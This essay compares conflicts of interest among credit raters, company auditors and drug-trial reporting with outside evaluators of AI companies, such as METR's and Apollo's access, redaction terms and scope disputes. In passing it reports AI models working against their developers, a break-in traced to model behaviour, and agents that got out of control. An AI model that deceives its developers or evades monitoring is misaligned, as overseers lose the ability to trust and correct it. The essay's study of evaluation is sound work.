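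Better information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, unless S&P had been marking bonds down because it knew too little about them. That is possible, and the default record is a better test of accuracy than the level of the ratings. But a paying client can give its assessor both better information and a reason to be generous. The same is true of an AI company that gives a paid evaluator unusually good access.

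Credit rating agencies would still have a conflict of interest if they went back to charging investors instead of borrowers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards what suited the paying investors. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* compares three agencies that charge borrowers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. S&P and Fitch both charge borrowers, so the difference between them suggests that ratings depend on more than who pays.

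### Mortgage investments before 2008

The stakes were much higher in the market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers. The safest layer gets its money first, so it can earn an AAA rating even if much of the pool is risky. Investors pay the most for AAA, so the bank wants that layer to be as large as possible, but a rating agency must agree to its size.

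Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. The AAA layers were on average 12.1% larger than the rating agency's own model implied. If the model allowed $500 million of AAA debt, an average adjustment would have raised that to about $560 million. Little in the CDOs themselves justified the adjustments, and the model's unadjusted results were more accurate than the agency's ratings.

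Another comparison by the same researchers, which Duflo and colleagues summarise, comes closer to isolating commercial pressure. Within one agency, the team that monitored existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team that rated new ones and dealt with clients. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency's general competence can't explain a gap between its own teams, though the monitoring team may have had newer information.

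In 2005 S&P had an updated model, E3, for rating CDOs. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, to which S&P agreed, an investment bank complained that the new model would make S&P miss "potential business opportunities". A senior manager then reported that its introduction had been "toned down and slowed down". In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia, though PBS noted that it did not have to admit wrongdoing. S&P also withdrew its claim that the federal government had sued in revenge for its 2011 downgrade of American government debt.

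Client pressure wasn't the only cause of the bad ratings. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found signs that S&P's ratings were somewhat inflated, but named overreliance on statistical models as one of the main causes of the disaster. The models didn't account for the way a bad economy could make many borrowers default together. More than 80% of the layers it studied had ratings from two or three agencies, which seems to make it harder for banks to shop around for a single generous rating.

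*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that a second rating gave investors little protection. AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Agencies also raised ratings above their own models' results when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Two AI evaluators competing for the same client could similarly move towards the more lenient judgement, and a reader might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

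The E3 episode suggests that bad models and client pressure were partly connected causes. If an agency delays a better model because clients dislike it, its ratings will keep containing errors from the old model that look like honest mistakes.

### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

Rating agencies can reply that their business depends on investors trusting them, so no single fee is worth the damage from a dishonest rating. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument before citing evidence against it. Sam Bonsall, who studies corporate bond ratings, told Penn State that the agencies "are acting responsibly because they have a reputation to maintain."

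This argument is much stronger for ordinary corporate bonds than for CDOs. Suppose an agency's future business is worth $2 billion, and favouring one client adds a 0.5% chance of a scandal that would destroy it, for an expected cost of $10 million. That risk would be worth taking to keep an investment bank that brings in $30 million a year, but not a manufacturer that pays $200,000. Corporate bonds came from many borrowers, most of them small clients, whereas a few large banks arranged many of the CDOs. Investors could also check an agency's corporate bond ratings against a long history of defaults, which CDOs lacked.

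S&P and Moody's survived the scandal and still dominate the market, partly because investors and regulators had built their grades into so many contracts and rules. The people making the decisions may also care more about this year's bonus than about the firm's reputation in ten years. Moody's employees told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that the agency emphasized revenue and market share more after its shares were listed.

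In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency could attract more plants to an auditor. Auditors known for accuracy could charge somewhat more, so some plants must have valued accuracy, but false reporting was still widespread. Reputation encourages accuracy only when the people who want accuracy have some influence over who gets the work. An experiment described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog supports this, since participants favored their clients less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might catch them.

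Evaluators of advanced AI would have few potential clients, each worth a large share of their income, and the catastrophes they assess are too rare to show whose estimates are accurate. If AI companies paid evaluators directly, their position would therefore be more like a CDO rater's than a corporate bond rater's.

### Company auditors after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which still let companies choose and pay their auditors but restricted the relationship in other ways.

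The act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Researchers who had looked for a link between consulting fees and bad audits got mixed results, so this change may be less important than Andersen's fees make it look. One reason for the mixed results may be that an auditor who earns nothing from consulting can still lose the job of auditing the company.

Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, also wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly. Congress required only the lead audit partner to change, every five years. Italy has long required companies to change firms, and Mara Cameran and colleagues found that audits there tended to be worse in the first three years after a change, while the new auditors were still learning the client's business. Gujarat had a three-year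 limit the whole time its auditors were inventing readings. Rotation stops an auditor from keeping a client indefinitely, but the client still chooses the replacement.

The act's other main change was to create a board to inspect auditors' work and fine those who break the rules. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so the inspectors, unlike the auditors, don't depend on any one company's goodwill. The evidence for this reform is better because some countries refused to let the board inspect auditors there, which gave researchers a comparison group. Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States and found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. More warnings don't always mean better audits, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in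 other ways. But the result fits the tentative evidence from Gujarat that auditors become more truthful when they expect somebody to repeat their work.

Inspection works less well if auditors know which work the inspectors will check. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. Its staff had used the lists to review those audits before the inspectors arrived. Anyone who re-tests an AI model to check an evaluator's findings would need to keep the choice of tests secret for the same reason.

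### The plan to assign rating agencies

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to stop banks from choosing who rated their new CDOs and similar products. Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed that a board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, choose the agency that would give each product its first rating. The bank would still pay, but it could no longer reward an agency for generous ratings by giving it more work. The board could have chosen agencies at random or given more work to those with better records.

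The House had not passed a similar plan, and when negotiators combined the two chambers' bills into the Dodd-Frank Act, they replaced the Senate's plan with a study. The act required the SEC to report within two years and then create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 without recommending the Senate's plan. The commission held a public discussion in May 2013 but never wrote a rule.

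The rating industry opposed the plan, but some objections to it were reasonable. Investors might treat a rating from an assigned agency as a government guarantee. An agency that was sure of getting work might do it carelessly. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that critics are wrong to expect that removing the reason to inflate ratings will be enough to make them accurate, since an agency also needs a reason to be accurate.

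The Gujarat experiment addressed the objection about carelessness by paying auditors for accuracy. That was possible because engineers could measure the same chimney again ten days later. A bond may take years to default, and a single default doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, so a board would find it much harder to tell which rating agencies deserved more work. Under proposals to pay AI evaluators from a shared fund, a second team could repeat an evaluator's tests within days if it had the same version of the model, but it would have no comparable way to check an estimate that the model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

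## Outside evaluators of AI models: access, redaction and publication

A second team can repeat an AI test only if the company lets it use the model, which gives companies power over evaluators they don't pay. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations even from staff at the leading ones, so no company can threaten to withdraw its funding. But a company can decline to invite METR back, and METR would then be limited to models that anyone can buy.

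Finished models may be the wrong ones to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. While a model is in internal use, the danger also depends on how closely the company's staff watch it. Apollo had an interest in arguing this, since it wanted to work inside the companies. But METR had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before their release, and the July break-in supports both claims.

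### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the dangers from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and explained how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report covering all four.

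The companies had no right to approve the public report. Some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right, so METR was more independent this time. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but only to notify them, and made small changes in response to their comments.

To get these terms, METR let any company leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of its confidential information. If five companies joined such a project and one left to hide something embarrassing, readers would see a favorable report on the other four and wouldn't know about the fifth. All four companies that METR named stayed to the end, but under these rules outsiders can't know whether any others joined and left. The option may still have been worth offering if the four would have refused to take part without it.

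The companies could also remove or anonymise any confidential fact about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR says it made these choices because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

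METR stands by its conclusions, and its account of the process gives some reason to trust them. METR says that the companies couldn't veto the report, that the claims it dropped were weak or irrelevant, and that the report mentioned every redaction important to its conclusions.

Dropping a finding to avoid offending a company is self-censorship, even if a careful editor might have cut the same sentence for being poorly supported. If METR cut weak criticisms but kept equally weak compliments, its report would favour the companies even though METR could defend every cut. Pillar saw intelligence managers do something similar when they questioned unwelcome drafts harder than agreeable ones. Outsiders can't check whether METR was even-handed because it hasn't published the claims it dropped. But they know to look for this problem only because METR disclosed that it had dropped claims, which evaluators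 rarely do.

METR also appears willing to criticise companies that give it access. In May 2026 it published its finding that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report was inadequate, and objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing. Three months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before. This doesn't show how other companies would react, particularly since Anthropic has built much of its reputation on being careful.

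### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

That deeper access led to the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work on the study at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or a little over half a year of one person's time. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

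METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks (those a computer can grade). METR was very unsure, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The public evidence includes an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks.

| How METR measured the change in pace | Estimate | Range |
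|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 | |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. First, Anthropic's own figures may understate its earlier progress. Suppose the company's index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 19 a year since, which is an increase in pace by a factor of 1.9. If the models were really improving by 13.5 points a year in the earlier period, the factor is only 1.4. Second, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing its models with theirs on benchmarks hides some of its progress.

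METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If so, and if the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. They also mention some disagreement within METR's team.

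Readers can't examine most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to state its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

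METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table helps readers see which parts of the argument rest on trust, and it would make it harder to quietly remove a crucial fact. But METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Mowshowitz points out that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found that no shortage of data or computing power was about to slow Anthropic down. This is one of its most worrying findings, because it means the pace could keep rising, and one of the hardest for anyone else to check.

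Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion but redacted the support for it. This does not look like an attempt to hide a danger, since a company that wanted to reassure the public would try to remove the conclusion. METR was even free to write that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The redactions still do harm, because someone who doubts that AI research is speeding up can point to 1.1, the lower end of the public range, and METR can't answer with its best evidence.

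The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Pressure sways conclusions most easily when the evidence is ambiguous, as with Iraq's weapons, so a second reader would be most useful in such cases.

Anthropic's reason is still respectable. A rival that learned which methods had worked could copy them, and people who worry about the speed of AI development also have reasons not to want that. In October 2025 METR had reviewed an earlier set of Anthropic's redactions and found them justified on balance. But nearly everything interesting that a company knows about its own research would help its competitors, so this reason hardly limits what the company may remove.

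### A request from Parliament

On 27 November the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the full report. White, who heads the company's British office, refused on 4 December (White, 2026). She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, and said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

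The committee's chairman replied the same day (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the information, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that the two things are different. Anthropic's argument is about rivals, and a committee of MPs isn't one. The company might reasonably fear a leak, since MPs have staff and talk to journalists, and few of the committee's members could judge the technical evidence. But the committee could solve both problems in the ordinary way, by nominating one or two qualified people to read the report at Anthropic's office and take nothing away. If Anthropic refused that too, it would be harder to believe that competition was its only concern.

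The committee can formally demand papers, but it has little power to make an American company hand them over. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment and thought it was worth accepting the redactions to get it. He suggests that the US Congress, which could enforce a demand more easily, should subpoena the full version.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, giving it "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

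Six METR staff now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

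As written, this right is much narrower than the one Anthropic had in the acceleration assessment, where it could remove anything non-public. The difference in practice will depend on the categories. Anthropic's examples of what it can't share include information about computing power and training, and an assessment of how fast research is moving relies heavily on both. If Anthropic again removes most of the best evidence from METR's next report on the subject, the new wording will have made little difference.

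OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. The agreements that OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are more limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them as voluntary but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

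| Evaluator and company | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, on the pace of research | Its conclusions, and the fact of any redaction. Anthropic could remove anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Much of what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Its own assessments. Anthropic may redact only within agreed categories |
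| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Whether models work against their developers, using selected models and training records | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to come out, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, with a test of monitoring planned | An assessment of that run, with OpenAI able to redact confidential information |
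| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use before the company has fixed it. But a delay of a few weeks could move an awkward finding from just before a model's release to just after it, when customers have already signed up. A fixed maximum delay, starting on the day the evaluator delivers its report, would give the company time to fix weaknesses while making it harder to hold back awkward findings until after a release.

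Apollo accepted an unusual condition that it can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI's formal confirmation.

The condition protects OpenAI from rumours, since engineers can be wrong about things outside their own work. It also gives the company a say over testimony that may be the only evidence of a problem. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. A bigger obstacle may be that engineers don't mention the monitor at all after October's dismissals.

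Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions and limits "meta-transparency", and treats it as essential to the deal. This safeguard has the most evidence behind it so far. The British committee acted on METR's disclosure that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. Nobody would have asked for a full report if METR had published the short one without comment. But the disclosure, like the price data that exposed Argentina's inflation figures, revealed that something was missing without supplying it.

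An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest that redaction terms don't address, and it has far more at stake than any fee. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could do more good, or be worth more, on its own, so this conflict may have passed. Mowshowitz still thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which would be useful to the company but isn't an independent check.

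Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. He found that its staff were too deferential to the banks and often afraid to speak up, even though the inspectors had the legal power to demand any document. METR's staff have no power to demand anything, and they work on company laptops among people they like.

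In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that a good assessment depends on expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Embedded evaluators' work is hard to repeat. If METR's six staff reach a conclusion from internal data that only they may see, no other evaluator can repeat the work unless Anthropic invites a second team.

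### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Less than three weeks after announcing its pilot, Apollo publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot's scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as if it were everything Apollo had come to assess. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

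The plan that OpenAI published in November was broader. Apollo was to assess four claims: that training had not encouraged models to work against the company, that strong tests could not provoke them to do so, that they had not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. The plan had two stages, and OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and records for the first. OpenAI could argue that it selected one part of one model's training for that stage. Apollo could fairly reply that this is too little to judge even the first claim. The text of their agreement would probably show which position is more accurate.

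A narrow scope is a greater threat to an assessment than redaction. The evaluator knows about a finding that the company redacts, but may never discover a problem in an area the company doesn't let it examine.

A clean result from a narrow test also tells readers very little. Suppose there is a 30% chance that OpenAI's training has taught a model to work against the company, and that the fault is equally likely to lie in any one of ten parts of the training. Apollo examines one part thoroughly and finds nothing. The chance of a fault somewhere falls only to

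0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%.

Researchers at the group Nightingale warned that OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Even so, a newspaper could truthfully run the headline that independent evaluators had worked inside OpenAI for four months and found no sign of subversion.

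Six weeks before the pilot, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that a developer should state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. It also warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. Stating the claims first helps in this pilot because readers can compare the four claims with whatever Apollo gets to examine.

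The complaint is encouraging in one way, because Apollo criticised OpenAI when it would have been easier to keep quiet until the pilot was over. Apollo is a small organisation that believes evaluators should be paid, and OpenAI is one of the few possible clients in its field. Apollo's staff were also still due to spend months in OpenAI's offices. Whether speaking up was wise will depend on whether OpenAI now widens the scope and invites Apollo back.

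### The reward for alarming results

Evaluators also have a reason to overstate risk. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, has pointed out that alarming results bring them publicity and funding. Senators seldom invite people to testify that there is little to worry about. Many of the evaluators' donors give because they fear advanced AI, and they might move on to a more urgent cause if an evaluator's reports were reassuring every year.

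METR gained funding and prominence while its findings were growing more serious. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre. In September, METR's president testified to the Senate about AI agents that had got out of control. But AI models were also becoming more capable and causing more incidents, which would have made honest findings more serious and increased demand for them. The growth in funding does not prove that METR exaggerated anything, and it came before the acceleration assessment.

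METR's record suggests that it doesn't seek out alarming results. In both of its 2026 reviews, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low. In 2025 it ran a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower, and newspapers around the world covered it, which suggests that surprising results get as much publicity as frightening ones. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration at Anthropic. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, which makes it less likely that they set out to find a factor of two.

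A sceptic could still ask why METR led with "about 2" when the comparison that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR published both figures and possible explanations for them, but its reason for leading with the higher one is presumably in the evidence that Anthropic removed. The redactions therefore hurt METR as well as the public, because they stop METR from clearing itself of the charge of exaggeration.

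Anthropic's agreement with METR does not settle the matter either. A company's admission is strong evidence only to the extent that it hurts the company, and this finding was only partly unwelcome. White's letter linked it to Anthropic's own calls for AI developers to slow down, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to investors who may have liked the idea of research moving at double speed.

The need for access and the reward for alarm may affect different sentences in the same report rather than cancel out. A company will resent criticism of its own conduct but may not mind a grave warning about AI in general, while donors and journalists will respond to the general warning. An evaluator under both pressures could end up too lenient on each company and too pessimistic about the industry. The pilot's rules would have allowed this, since METR avoided comparing companies but was free to draw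 its own conclusions about all four together. There is no evidence that METR's overall conclusions were too pessimistic. Researchers could look for the pattern by checking whether evaluators' general warnings prove more or less accurate over time than what they write about particular companies.

### Who would pay and who would choose

Most proposals for making evaluators more independent deal with money, but METR's experience suggests that access matters at least as much. Reforms can change who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, and whether the company may refuse it access.

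| Remedy | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AEF-1 standard | Whoever paid before | The company | Yes |
| A pooled fund | Several companies or donors, through the fund | The fund's managers | Yes, unless a law forbids it |
| A clearinghouse | The company, through an intermediary | The intermediary, if the rules let it assign evaluators | Yes, unless a law forbids it |
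| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | No, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The company | The company, among bodies the state has approved | Yes |
| The White House Accord | The company or the evaluator's donors | The company | Yes, since the pledge is voluntary |

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and openness about methods. It does not require evaluators to give up any source of funding, but it can help them bargain with AI companies. Apollo negotiating alone has to worry that OpenAI will choose a less demanding evaluator. If every respected evaluator insisted on the same minimum, OpenAI would have no other respected evaluator to choose. This works only while they all keep insisting. The companies could also turn to large consulting firms, which have other work to win from them. Anthropic already uses Accenture as an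 evaluator, and gives it less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

Under a pooled fund, companies would pay in by a fixed formula, and people who didn't work for them would hire the evaluators. No company could then reward or punish an evaluator through its fee. A clearinghouse could do the same for single assessments by taking the company's money and assigning an evaluator. If it only gave the company a list to choose from, the company could still pick the evaluator with the strongest reputation for leniency.

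The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for separating the payer from the assessor, but the plants there had no right to turn an auditor away. AI companies can refuse an evaluator, and a pooled fund wouldn't change that. METR's funding is already close to ideal, with many donors and no AI companies among them, yet it still offered four companies the option to withdraw without public disclosure.

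Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where many firms could measure the smoke from a chimney. Apollo specialises in models that deceive their developers and SecureBio in biological dangers, so choosing between them at random would often send the wrong one. It would be better for managers to match evaluators to tasks by skill, provided that the AI companies had no part in appointing the managers.

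SB 315, the Illinois law on yearly audits, is the only one of these remedies that makes an outside check compulsory. It takes away a company's strongest means of resisting a check, which is to refuse it, but lets the company choose its auditor. The auditor must be financially independent, so it can't own shares in the company, but the company can still replace it with a more agreeable one the following year. The law's effect on what auditors write won't be known until the first audits are written, and the industry could change a lot in the two years before then.

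Under California's SB 813, the state can refuse to approve a verification body that lacks skill or independence. This should remove the worst choices, but companies needn't use any of the approved bodies. If customers, insurers or courts come to expect a certificate, companies may feel obliged to get one. They would then have a reason to look for a lenient certifier, just as banks had a reason to look for lenient ratings.

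The White House Accord will produce results soonest. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is loose, since Anthropic describes it as a promise to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", and it lets the companies choose them. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as fulfilling the pledge. The companies will easily meet the deadline if a pilot limited to one part of one model's training is enough.

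None of these remedies would have let a second reader see METR's missing evidence. That would take a law requiring companies to give the unredacted version of any outside assessment to a public body with its own experts and a duty of confidentiality. The body wouldn't need to publish the evidence, only to state whether it supported the evaluator's conclusion. This would catch evaluators who had been too lenient as well as those who had exaggerated. Britain could give the job to its AI Security Institute, though the institute helps fund METR, whose work it would be checking. In the United States the job would probably fall to CAISI, whose officials have stopped publishing most of what they find.

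## Selective publication and rules fixed in advance

A set of published results can mislead even when every figure is true, as when the American testing centre publishes its findings on Chinese models but few of those on American ones. Detecting the problem requires a list of all the tests, including unpublished ones, because repeating the published tests won't reveal it.

### What doctors read about antidepressants

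Medicine has such a list. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report its main trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sees each trial's plan before the trial starts. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's files to find 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, then searched medical journals for each trial. A trial was positive if the drug clearly beat a placebo on the trial's main measure.

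| Where the trials appear | Trials | Looked positive |
|---|---|---|
| FDA files | 74 | 38 (51%) |
| Medical journals | 51 | 48 (94%) |

According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 went unpublished, and 11 of the other 14 were presented as positive. The drugs did beat placebos on average, but their advantage looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

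Researchers can make a failed trial look successful by switching outcomes, which means promoting a minor measure to the main one after seeing the results. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to help on any one measure, a trial with ten unrelated measures has a 40% chance of showing an apparent benefit on at least one. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 depression trials, including Turner's 74. Of the 52 negative or questionable ones, 25 were published in journals. Ten of those appeared positive because researchers had omitted or switched outcomes, and five more had summaries claiming that the treatment worked. The other ten had neither problem.

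Companies can also hide a failed trial by pooling its results with those of other trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that one trial of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 articles that pooled results this way. Only 5% of the pooled articles in the study reached a negative conclusion, and those conclusions were all about safety.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Half were negative, and companies reported seven of those 15 honestly, compared with about one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. Yet a doctor looking up vilazodone would have found two trials, both positive, while the FDA knew of five more that had failed.

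### Registering trials in advance

A trial registry is a public list on which researchers describe a trial and name its main outcome before they report the results. If they register early enough, readers can see when a trial's results are never published or its main outcome changes. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials.

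*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| When researchers published | Registered before publication | Found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 0 of 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 of 25 | 2 (8%) |

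Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the share of successes might have stayed close to the old level. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out some other explanations. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods. Nearly all trials this large get published, so a change in which ones were published can't explain the drop either.

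The comparison still doesn't prove that registration was the cause. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance and all of the later ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could account for the difference. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so they may have been registered well after they began.

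The trials also measured different things. More than half of the earlier ones, but only four of the later ones, tracked changes such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which drugs can often improve more easily than they can prevent deaths or heart attacks. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because about half of the earlier trials that counted deaths, strokes and similar events also found a benefit.

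The newer antidepressants provide another rough test of registration. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a registry number, and companies honestly reported six of those. They honestly reported one of the seven trials without a number and left the other six unpublished. But five of those seven tested vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect the conduct of that drug's makers more than the effect of registration.

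Turner and colleagues summarise one study that found less publication bias among heart and diabetes drugs approved after the 2007 law than among those approved before it. Another study they summarise found that the rate of proper registration and reporting for depression trials had risen but was still very low years after both became compulsory. Enforcement has been lax, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and many journals still publish trials that were registered late or never. Registration probably helps, but companies can ignore the requirement when it isn't enforced.

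### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately made an argument suggesting that such rules may be unnecessary. Suppose three AI companies have each run the same safety test. Customers know that the scores were 90, 60 and 30, but not which company got which. A company can publish its score at no cost but can't lie about it. If all three stay silent, customers' best guess for each company will be 60, the average.

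1. The company with 90 publishes, because 90 is better than 60.
2. The two silent companies now average 45, so the company with 60 publishes too.
3. Customers can tell that the last company scored 30, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

The same thing happens with any number of companies, since the best of those still silent always wants to set itself apart. If customers assume that a silent company is the worst, every company except the worst will publish.

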